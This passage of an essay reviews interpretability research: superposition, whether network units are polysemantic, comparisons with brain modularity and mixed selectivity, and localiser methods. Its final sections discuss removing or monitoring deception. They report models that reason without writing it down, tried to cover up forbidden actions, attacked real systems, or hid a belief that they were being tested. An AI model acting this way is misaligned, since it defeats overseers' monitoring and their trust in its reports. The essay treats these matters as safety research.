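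The more general argument is that a model trained on much of the internet must represent far more things than it has units in a layer, so if each thing is a feature, some units have to respond to several. The weak point is the assumption that each thing is a separate feature with its own direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested part of this assumption by adding a vector to a language model's activity. In the simplest theory, adding more of the same vector should only produce more of the same feature, but one vector made the model do four different tasks at four different strengths. The simplest theory therefore isn't a safe rule, although Hewitt accepts that a surprising amount of the structure in networks is linear.

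Superposition may occur in only some parts of a model. Most language models are transformers, which handle text in tokens (words or parts of words). For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Much of the computation happens in blocks called MLPs, whose units are what researchers usually mean by a language model's "neurons". Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that the residual stream uses superposition but the MLP units do not, because space is scarcer in the stream, which all the layers share, and because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

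This fits a result in the survey by Shi and colleagues that, for some families of simple logical tasks, a network needs more units to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. If storing takes fewer units than computing, superposition makes more sense in the part of the model that carries information from layer to layer. Linsefors's view is still an expectation, supported by toy models and one method of dividing up a network's weights.

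### A second look at the cats, cars and dogs

Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, goes further and argues that the original examples were mistakes. The journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that, in Cammarata's new reading, the cat-and-car unit detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a flame and the jets of water from a fireboat excite it, and round things such as balls and wheels suppress it.

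The earlier reading relied on feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image step by step until it excites a unit as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 was trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur whatever the unit detected. Cammarata's team made the synthetic images activate the network more as real photographs do. They also looked at what suppressed the unit most, which can't be learned from the images that excite it.

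The dog units in the 2020 circuit have a similar explanation. According to 高, they detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Dogs in photographs often do, and so do cars seen from the front. The signal then passes to later units, some of which help to recognise cars and others dogs.

In 2020, Cammarata and Olah thought that the network was storing the car among the dog units so that later units could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later unit reads that combination. This is the strongest part of the argument, because a network gains nothing by storing a feature in superposition if it never recovers it. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. But correcting two famous examples does not show that superposition is rare, and "V shapes" is broad enough to fit many pictures after the fact. The description would be more convincing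 if people could use it alone to predict how the unit responds to new images.

### A vision model with legible units

InceptionV1's last layer had almost no units that anyone could interpret. Cammarata attributes this to design faults that overloaded the network's later layers, and to poor tools. He trained an improved version of the same size on the same data, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret.

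Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition to make up for a lack of space, the small ones should have units that respond to unrelated things. Instead, he found that their units covered broader categories. A small network might have one unit for many kinds of car, while a large one might have separate units for particular kinds.

高 describes a more extreme test in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten units were still interpretable. One unit for curves and rings had replaced about ten units that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

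The second test counts only weakly against the superposition theory, because curves occur in almost every photograph. Features that common would interfere constantly if superposed, so the theory gives little reason to expect superposition there. The first test is harder to dismiss because particular kinds of car are rare. Both tests depend on someone judging which things are related, and a broad category can sometimes be hard to distinguish from a mixture.

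Cammarata's explanation for most polysemantic units is "recursive generalization". As a network learns, a unit extends its response to something similar to what it already detects, then repeats this from the new response. One unit in a language model began by detecting "iy", then responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the unit had two unrelated functions. If most mixing arises this way, knowing one thing a unit responds to helps predict the others. Under superposition, the combination is close to arbitrary, because the network could have packed its features in many other ways that worked almost as well.

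### What counts as one job

Units in language models used to look even harder to interpret than those in InceptionV1. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small model, the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could interpret it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in the same year could explain about 1.7 per cent of units, by its most generous measure.

Cammarata counts the positive and negative activity of each unit in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate "poles", and now estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A unit that rises for one thing and falls for something unrelated would count as two poles with one job each, whereas a neuroscientist would call a neuron like that mixed.

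The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says that they depend heavily on how much weight weak activity gets. One unit responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages and references to steam engines. Another responds to Donald Trump, and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Including the weak responses makes a unit's range look broader, though the extra items are usually related to the main one.

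Researchers can also define weak activity in different ways. Suppose a *Titanic* unit's strongest activity is 10. In a million tokens of text, its activity exceeds 5 on 300 tokens, all about the *Titanic*, and lies between 1 and 5 on another 9,700 about ships in general. A researcher who keeps everything above half the maximum will say that the unit detects the *Titanic*. One who keeps the top 1 per cent of tokens will include all 10,000, of which 97 per cent are about ships in general. Researchers more often use percentiles, but Cammarata prefers not to apply one standard to every unit, and calls the overall score a rough guide that nobody should optimise or rely on too heavily.

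An imperfect tool can make a unit look more mixed than it is. Some of the *Titanic* unit's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it analysed only the preceding text.

### Are the weak responses important?

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can ignore weak activity. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model in which a router sends each token to a few groups of MLP units. For every token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen groups to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent.

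Most units had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each unit. Another model could use the description to tell passages that activated the unit from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Agents could also write passages that activated units more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token body of text.

This is much better evidence than a list of memorable units, but it still favours a unit's main function over any others. Random text is an easy comparison, and someone who knew only that the InceptionV1 unit responded to cats could have found a picture that activated it strongly without learning that it also responded to cars. A small average rise in loss could also hide a large rise on some rare kind of text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some units really are polysemantic.

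In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 models. In each of the four families without a router, larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many units, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

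The Qwen model had also looked sparser than it was, because Tigges and colleagues had excluded one group of units that is always switched on. With that group included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active units, not 7.8. These results show that a model made entirely of legible units could be very hard to understand, since even one prediction may involve hundreds of thousands of them, but they don't show that the units are polysemantic. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent estimate separately.

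Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support Cammarata with a different approach, examining what a unit adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One unit in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Bible. In both cases it promotes the word "John", because the answers are John the Ripper and John, the Gospel writer. Judged only by what activates it, the unit would seem clearly polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

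Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite view in *NeuronScope*, describing polysemantic units as widespread in language models. They built a system that divides each unit's activity into separate meanings. The system might well list "password software" and "the Bible" as two meanings of the John unit, and both would be accurate, one as a description of the unit's inputs and the other of its effect.

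Several researchers doubt that the essay changes much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Christopher Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's, because knowing what each unit responds to is only a small part of knowing how a model reaches an answer. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

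### Thresholds in networks and in cortex

The 90 per cent figure and the claim that mixed selectivity is ubiquitous in cortex rest on different kinds of threshold, so comparing them does not show that artificial networks are less mixed than brains. Neuroscientists usually test whether a variable has a *detectable* effect on a neuron, whereas Cammarata asks what a unit's *strong* activity represents.

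A hypothetical neuron fires at 40 spikes per second for faces and 5 for other things, plus 1 more when the animal expects a reward. Its rate varies randomly between trials, with a standard deviation of 5. With 20 trials with a reward and 20 without, the uncertainty in the difference is about 1.6 spikes per second, so an experimenter would probably miss the effect of reward and call the neuron pure. With 1,000 trials of each kind, the uncertainty falls to about 0.2, and the experimenter would call the same neuron mixed. By Cammarata's standard, it would be a face neuron in either case.

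Many artificial networks give exactly the same output every time they process the same input, so even the smallest effect is detectable. Almost every unit would count as mixed if researchers applied the neuroscientists' test to them. If neuroscientists counted only strong responses, many of their mixed neurons would instead count as specialised, with weak responses to other things. The choice of which responses to count already matters in studies of cortex. Tsao and colleagues required a twofold difference before they called a neuron face-selective, and Posani and colleagues excluded neurons whose activity the task did little to explain.

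In an artificial network, researchers can delete the weak activity and see whether the model performs worse. Nobody can yet do this in a monkey. The result there might be different, because a population of neurons can carry information that the usual test does not detect in any single neuron, as Rigotti and colleagues found.

"Mixed" and "polysemantic" also mean different things. A unit that fires only for red circles has nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, but nobody would call it polysemantic, because it clearly responds to only one kind of thing. The unit that detects symmetrical objects facing the camera may well combine several variables too. Conversely, a V-shape detector looks polysemantic to someone who sorts pictures into animals and vehicles, but might look purely selective to someone who varies only shape.

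Some human neurons could fit Cammarata's account. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which researchers found in a patient, also responded to Lisa Kudrow. The two women starred in the same television series, so the response to Kudrow could have arisen from the response to Aniston, although Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention the neuron as evidence that neurons represent several concepts.

The prefrontal neurons that Rigotti and colleagues recorded are harder to describe in this way. One, for example, responded to a combination of objects, order and type of test with no obvious theme. However, the experimenters chose the objects and their order arbitrarily, so the task, unlike text or photographs, contained few natural categories for a neuron to learn. In the experiment by Wójcik and colleagues, the combination of colour and shape did have a meaning, and the neurons gradually came to track that combination.

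## What interpretability researchers have taken from neuroscience

Interpretability researchers took much of their vocabulary from neuroscience, including "neuron", "selectivity" and "lesion". They may also have taken from it the mistaken expectation that an artificial network will have separate parts for separate abilities. Some have expected this because they pictured the brain as a set of specialised regions and assumed that artificial networks resemble brains. Much of the cortex does not fit that picture, and other researchers have drawn the opposite lesson from neurons with mixed selectivity.

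### From brain regions to removable modules

In 2021, AI safety researchers debated an argument, based on an analogy with the brain, that training might divide an artificial network into parts with separate functions. Neuroscientists have linked language, memory and emotion to particular brain regions, and artificial networks resemble brains in that both learn from experience and represent things in the joint activity of many units. If training did divide a network this way, developers could find the part responsible for deception, or for pursuing goals, and disable it by setting its weights to zero.

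The argument concerns modules that emerge while a single network learns, not ones that engineers build in. Such a module would be a set of strongly interconnected units with its own function. It would not have to be encapsulated, so the argument does not depend on Fodor's account of the mind.

Daniel Filan and colleagues (2021) deleted many of the weights in trained networks, grouped the units with a clustering program, and found the networks' connections surprisingly modular. It was less clear whether such clusters have separate functions. By then, researchers had found circuits with recognisable functions, but also units that seemed to respond to unrelated things.

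Disabling a module would probably damage useful abilities too. The proposed remedy was to retrain the rest of the network, in the hope that it would recover the useful abilities without the unwanted one. A more speculative idea was to train a network to misbehave in limited ways, so that it would form a module for misbehaviour that developers could remove.

Critics mostly attacked the premise that the brain should be our default guide to artificial networks unless we have specific reasons to think otherwise. One replied that houses could be the default guide under the same rule, because the specific reasons would determine all the conclusions. Another suggested listing specific similarities between networks and brains and asking what each implies. A third thought the argument did not need the rule, since modules seem common in large systems that develop through many small improvements. The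 rule was then weakened to the claim that knowledge of brains is often a good starting point. That claim is reasonable, but it only weakly supports expecting a removable module for deception, an ability that neuroscientists have not traced to a single region in people either.

### Short connections and feature "lobes"

Brain-inspired modular training penalises long connections in artificial networks, imitating a cause of modularity in the brain. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) start from the observation that long nerve fibres take up space and energy, while distance has no effect in an ordinary artificial network. If someone shuffled the units within a layer and kept their connections, the network would compute the same thing.

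Their method gives every unit a position on a plane or in three-dimensional space. Training penalises each connection by its length multiplied by the size of its weight, so a weight of 2 over a distance of 3 adds a penalty of 6. Shrinking the weight would lower the penalty but might make the network less accurate. Moving the unit to a distance of 1 would lower the penalty to 2 without changing what the network computes. Ordinary training cannot move units, so the program periodically swaps two units in the same layer if this reduces the total penalty.

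On small tasks, the networks separated into clusters visible in a drawing of the connections. Networks learning a formula with independent inputs processed those inputs in separate pathways, and networks learning a formula built from smaller ones formed a recognisable subnetwork for each smaller formula. A penalty on long connections can therefore produce modules, at least in tasks with obvious parts, but these results give no reason to expect modules in networks trained without that penalty.

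Researchers have also borrowed the word "lobe" from neuroscience to describe groups of features in an ordinary language model. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Yuxiao Li, Max Tegmark and colleagues, 2024) grouped candidate features from sparse autoencoders both by which ones tended to be active in the same stretches of text and by which ones had similar directions. The two groupings matched far better than chance. Features for mathematics and computer code, for instance, formed one such lobe.

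The comparison suggests more than the finding supports. A surgeon could remove a lobe of the brain because it is a piece of tissue, but a feature lobe is a range of directions in a layer's activity, and every unit in the layer may contribute to it. Features that occur in similar texts might have similar directions simply because they have similar meanings, so the result does not show that the model could still write essays without its mathematics lobe.

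A review by Salatiello (2026), *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the broadest claim for modularity. It defines a modular system as one whose parts have strong internal connections and weak connections to one another. It cites Fodor's book, among other works, for the statement that brains are modular, but Fodor's modules must meet a different requirement, encapsulation. The review also finds modules at every scale, from single neurons to networks of cortical areas, and counts the layers of an artificial network as modules. If the word is used this broadly, almost any complex system would be modular.

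Salatiello's theoretical argument relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Salatiello infers that designers should build specialised modules for specific problems. But that average includes problems with no pattern. The problems people care about have a lot in common, so one general method might do well on most of them. Massive modularists left a similar gap when they inferred specialised mechanisms from specialised problems.

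The review also points out that training the language model GPT-3 took an estimated 1,287 megawatt hours, about 400 times what a human brain uses in its first 18 years. This is a good reason to study how brains save energy, but brains differ from language models in many ways, so the comparison does not show that modules account for the saving.

### Researchers who start from populations

Other interpretability researchers cite neuroscience for the opposite purpose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from many of the field's main organisations, traces early work on single units to the "neuron doctrine", the idea that individual neurons are the basic working parts of the nervous system. Researchers later found that single neurons in both brains and artificial networks respond to several things. For brains, the review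 cites prefrontal recordings by Rigotti and colleagues and parietal recordings by Raposo and colleagues.

The review concludes that a network does not divide naturally into its units or layers, or into attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Attention heads also respond to several things. Some representations seem to extend over several layers, and experiments that change a whole layer at once affect too much.

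Sharkey and colleagues also do not treat human thought as a default guide to how networks work. Some image models recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. One small network learned to add numbers as if on a clock face by combining waves of different frequencies, and researchers understood this method only after the network had learned it.

These views do not come from too tidy a picture of the brain. If anything, the review errs in the other direction by too quickly treating neurons with mixed selectivity and polysemantic units as the same discovery. Cammarata now denies that most units are polysemantic. However, the conclusion rests mainly on evidence from artificial networks, so it would still hold if neuroscientists changed their minds about the cortex.

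*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends borrowing methods from neuroscience. It warns that examining neurons one at a time is often not enough, and notes that a complete map of a tiny worm's neurons and connections did not by itself explain the worm's behaviour. It proposes studying both behaviour and the activity of whole populations of neurons.

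He et al. take their framework from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system. At the highest level, a cash register adds prices. At the next, it adds the last digits first and carries any extra to the next column. At the lowest, gears or electronic circuits carry out these steps. He et al. apply the same levels to deception by an AI system. Researchers would have to define lying for such a system, work out how it combines what is true with an intention to mislead, and find out whether particular parts of the network represent these things or the whole network does, which the proposal leaves open.

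Representation engineering, which He and colleagues trace to a "Hopfieldian" tradition in neuroscience, adopts the population view. That tradition explains thought by patterns of activity across populations of cells, not by connections between individual cells. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023), who named representation engineering, gave a language model contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest or dishonest, and looked for a direction in its activity that separated them. They could then push the activity along that direction to change how the model behaved. This requires no specialised unit, but it makes a simplifying assumption of its own, that honesty has a fairly stable direction. Hewitt's finding that one vector made a model do a different task at each of four strengths is a reason to test that assumption each time.

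### Localisers in language models

Researchers who borrow a method from neuroscience can also import an assumption about the brain. Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the language localiser to language models, selecting the units whose activity differed most between sentences and non-words. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) notes that removing these units made the models significantly worse at language tasks. The units' activity also predicted human brain activity better than the activity of randomly chosen units did.

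A localiser always returns a set of units, because some units must differ more than others between the conditions it compares. It would return one even if the network had no natural division between language and everything else. The case for a language network in the model therefore depends on which other abilities get worse when those units are removed.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, think that the localiser may have picked the wrong units. A few units in a language model reach values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, so their values may differ greatly between two kinds of text whatever their function. Merely storing these values less precisely can make a model fail, so removing the units might damage every ability, not only language. Setting any unit to zero can also do harm because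 units are seldom exactly zero and later layers have not learned to handle it.

One precaution is to remove the same number of units at random and compare the damage. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) did this with tests covering many points of grammar. Each test checks whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair, such as one with "the keys are" over one with "the keys is". The researchers located units for each point of grammar, and the table gives averages over all of them.

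| Share of units removed | Average effect of removing grammar units | Average effect of removing random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 5.34 per cent | 0.97 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 15.17 per cent | 12.72 per cent |

Removing the smallest set does more than five times as much damage as removing a random one, which is good evidence that a model's grammar depends heavily on a few units. Removing random units would cause most of the damage that removing the larger set does, so the borders of any "grammar region" depend on how many units the researcher includes. The comparison measures how important the units are for grammar, but not whether they serve only grammar.

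A double dissociation is a stricter test. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for one between Chinese and English in 17 models. Removing the units most important for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in all 17. Only five models showed a double dissociation, in which removing the English units also harmed English significantly more than Chinese.

The same data passed a weaker test in every model. Suppose that removing Chinese units lowers the Chinese score by 5 points and the English score by 1, while removing English units lowers both scores by 2. The test adds the two differences, 4 and 0, and the positive total counts as evidence for separate languages even though the English units are not specialised at all. The results also depended on the method used to identify important units. The data still showed that most models have *some* localisable structure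 specific to a language. This finding concerns two languages, so it is only weak evidence about whether models separate language from thought.

Researchers have also used localisers to study abilities other than language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applies them to 13 models and argues that reasoning about other people's minds shares mechanisms with understanding what a speaker implies.

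Neuroscientists learned to be wary of such searches after a 2009 experiment, which Méloux and colleagues recall. Researchers put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. With a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, a search through a million units would produce about a thousand "social" units by chance.

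Méloux and colleagues extend their warning about sparse autoencoders to experiments that intervene on a network. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. Interpretability researchers may learn more from how neuroscientists corrected their mistakes than from their maps of the brain.

### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

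Hanna and colleagues also ran their own test of whether language models separate language from thought. It was based on a proposal by Kyle Mahowald and colleagues (2024), including Kanwisher and Fedorenko. They distinguish formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts and follow a situation). In people, the language network supports formal competence. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that language models might reason better if they had a similar division.

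The researchers chose five formal tasks, five functional tasks, and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One formal task was to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, and another was to form the plural of an invented word. The functional tasks included naming a country's capital and remembering which object was in a particular box.

For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that is enough to do the task. To test a circuit for choosing the plural verb, they gave the model "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced all activity outside the circuit with the activity produced by "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model should still choose "are".

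They measured this with a score called faithfulness:

*F* = (*m*<sub>C</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) / (*m* − *m*<sub>0</sub>).

Here *m* is the whole model's performance, *m*<sub>C</sub> is the circuit's, and *m*<sub>0</sub> is the performance when all the activity comes from the altered sentence. Suppose the model's preference for plural verbs is 0.8 with the original sentence and −0.8 with the altered one. A circuit with a preference of 0.56 then has a faithfulness of 1.36/1.6, or 85 per cent. The researchers used the smallest circuit that reached 85 per cent faithfulness. The average circuit size ranged from 0.71 per cent of a model's connections, for subject–verb agreement, to 3 per cent, for remembering the colours of objects.

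They compared circuits by overlap and by cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
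|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Pairs of formal tasks share only slightly more of their connections than other pairs of tasks do, whereas they would share most of them if models had a language network like the human one. The circuits still overlap more than they would by chance. Two random circuits that each contain 2 per cent of a model's connections would have an overlap of only about 0.01.

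Some of the overlap comes from a "backbone" of MLP blocks that runs through all the layers and belongs to every circuit. A brain localiser would not detect it, because it subtracts one condition from another and so removes whatever the two have in common. When Hanna and colleagues left out the backbone, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. They also tested sums written in symbols and the repetition of random tokens, in case the functional tasks overlapped with the formal ones only because they used sentences. The overlap with formal tasks was still about 0.09.

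Cross-task faithfulness gives more support to a division between formal and functional tasks. A circuit for one formal task performed better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and a clustering program put all five formal tasks in one group. The researchers value this measure because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most. But the median faithfulness between formal tasks was 0.11, which means a typical grammar circuit achieves only about a ninth of the model's performance on another grammar task, so the models seem to have related mechanisms for grammar rather than a single shared one.

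### A search for decoupled modules

The criticism that interpretability researchers borrow too tidy a picture of the brain applies to *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) more than to most papers. It introduces its search for modules by stating that the human brain contains "highly specialized and decoupled function modules", and it illustrates brain modules and language-model modules side by side.

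They recorded the activity of all the MLP units in three Qwen2.5 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, while the models read varied texts. Their program sorted the units and the texts into the same number of groups and paired each group of units with a group of texts. It then moved one unit or text at a time to the group that most improved a score. The score rises when units are more active on the texts paired with their group, and falls when some groups are very small.

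With ten modules in the largest model, the program scored about 50 per cent higher than the best standard clustering method on the measure the program was designed to maximise. As a more independent test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category, such as mathematics or translation, from the average activity of each module. The classifier was right 75 per cent of the time with the program's modules and 73 per cent with those from the best standard method.

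The modules had recognisable themes, which another language model labelled from the texts that activated them most. When the researchers asked for 20 modules instead of ten in the 3-billion-parameter model, a programming module split into more specialised ones, including one for debugging.

This is reasonable evidence that different kinds of text activate different units, but weak evidence that the modules are decoupled, because the program had to assign every unit to exactly one module. A unit that was equally active for mathematics and code would still be placed in only one. Yu and colleagues describe this constraint as a simplification and mention earlier work in which the sets of units for different functions overlapped considerably.

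The researchers' grid of results, with high activity along the diagonal and low activity elsewhere, is also weaker evidence than it looks. They measured each unit's activity relative to its own average, so a unit that is above average for its own texts must be below average for the others taken together. Units that varied smoothly from one theme to the next would produce a similar grid. The evidence shows only which units are active together, so it doesn't establish what a model could no longer do without them.

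### When a brain is evidence about a network

Evidence about brains applies to artificial networks only if the same cause is at work in both. Birds and aeroplanes both have wings because both need lift, but that is no reason to expect aeroplanes to have feathers. To argue that networks will have modules because brains do, we need a cause that produces modules in both. The argument that networks will lack modules because cortical neurons mix variables requires a shared cause of mixing, and it also assumes that mixing rules out modules. That assumption is false, since networks with mixed units can keep tasks in separate subspaces.

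The need to keep connections short is a good explanation for specialised *regions* in the brain, because it favours placing cells that work together close together. Language models are not trained under this constraint, and the units within a layer have no spatial arrangement. An ability could still depend on its own set of units, but they need not be in one place. Even where the constraint applies, it does not favour pure selectivity. Salatiello cites an experiment by Jascha Achterberg and colleagues (2023) in which artificial networks penalised for long connections developed both modules and mixed selectivity.

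The argument from energy applies less well to artificial networks. In the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, giving some variables their own neurons can save a brain energy by keeping baseline firing rates low. Developers often penalise a network's large weights, which has a partly similar effect, but they do not usually penalise its activity. Units in many current language models can also take negative values, which makes a baseline unnecessary.

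Evolution may have favoured modules because environments change. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005) simulated the evolution of small circuits whose goal kept switching between combinations of the same sub-goals. The circuits became modular, with parts that matched the sub-goals, whereas circuits with a fixed goal usually did not. Jeff Clune and colleagues (2013) found that modules could also evolve under a fixed goal if selection also penalised connections.

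Training a language model does not closely resemble either simulation, because the text mixes many subjects together and the goal is always to predict the next token. Carruthers's argument that evolution must be able to alter parts separately also applies poorly to training. Mutations are random, so a change that helps one part may ruin another. A training program calculates how every weight affects the error and adjusts them all together, so it can improve parts that depend on one another.

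The most plausible shared cause is the structure of the tasks. Katharina Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues (2022) trained an image network to recognise both faces and objects, with no penalty on wiring, and the network still largely separated the two tasks in its later layers. If two tasks need different calculations, any learner might do better to keep them apart.

Findings about the brain support conclusions about an artificial network only when the two face similar tasks. People hear and read language alongside sights, touches and movements, whereas a language model receives arithmetic, gossip and geography all as text and predicts the next token in each case. The human language network is therefore poor evidence that a language model will separate language from thought.

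Inferences about mixing must meet the same requirement. Random connections are a better candidate for a shared cause than protection against noise, since they easily produce mixed selectivity and artificial networks start with random weights. Brains may mix variables to protect against noise, but most artificial networks have little of it. Learning can later remove much of the mixing that random connections produce, as it did in the monkeys that Wójcik and colleagues studied. Researchers have to measure directly how much remains in a trained language model.

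### Removing or monitoring a dangerous capability

To remove a capability cleanly, developers must find everything that supports it and spare whatever the model uses for other things. Deception would be hard to isolate. A model that deceives someone has to represent what is true, predict what the person will believe, and choose words that create a false belief. Teaching a student or clearing up a misunderstanding also requires the first two abilities. Only the last step is specific to deception, and it might be a small change in how the model combines abilities it uses all the time.

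In experiments on language models, circuits for quite different tasks shared some connections, so removing one circuit may damage others. A network may also hold the same information in several places. When Saha and colleagues deleted the directions that best predicted motion and colour, their networks still judged both almost as well as before. Deleting a "deception direction" could likewise leave a model able to deceive, so developers would have to test for deception afterwards under many conditions before trusting the removal.

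Developers could instead decide in advance where a capability should go. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2024) proposed gradient routing, in which chosen training data can change only chosen parts of the network, so that developers can later delete those parts. This is close to the 2021 suggestion of growing a module to remove it, but it does not rely on the network forming the module by itself. Developers do need to know which data teach the dangerous capability.

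Monitoring is less demanding, because a monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour. A weighted sum of thousands of units can provide that signal, even if none of them is specialised. But the signal must be very reliable. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of deceptive responses and 1 per cent of honest ones. In a million responses, it will catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones.

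The leading laboratories have moved towards uses of this kind. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these produce behaviour. It now gives priority to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

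One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, including when they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

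Some of the new tools describe a model's activity without looking for modules. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Researchers can read these descriptions without knowing which units carry the belief or whether those units carry anything else.

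The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. A description can therefore be plausible but wrong, so the researchers checked their audit findings with other methods.
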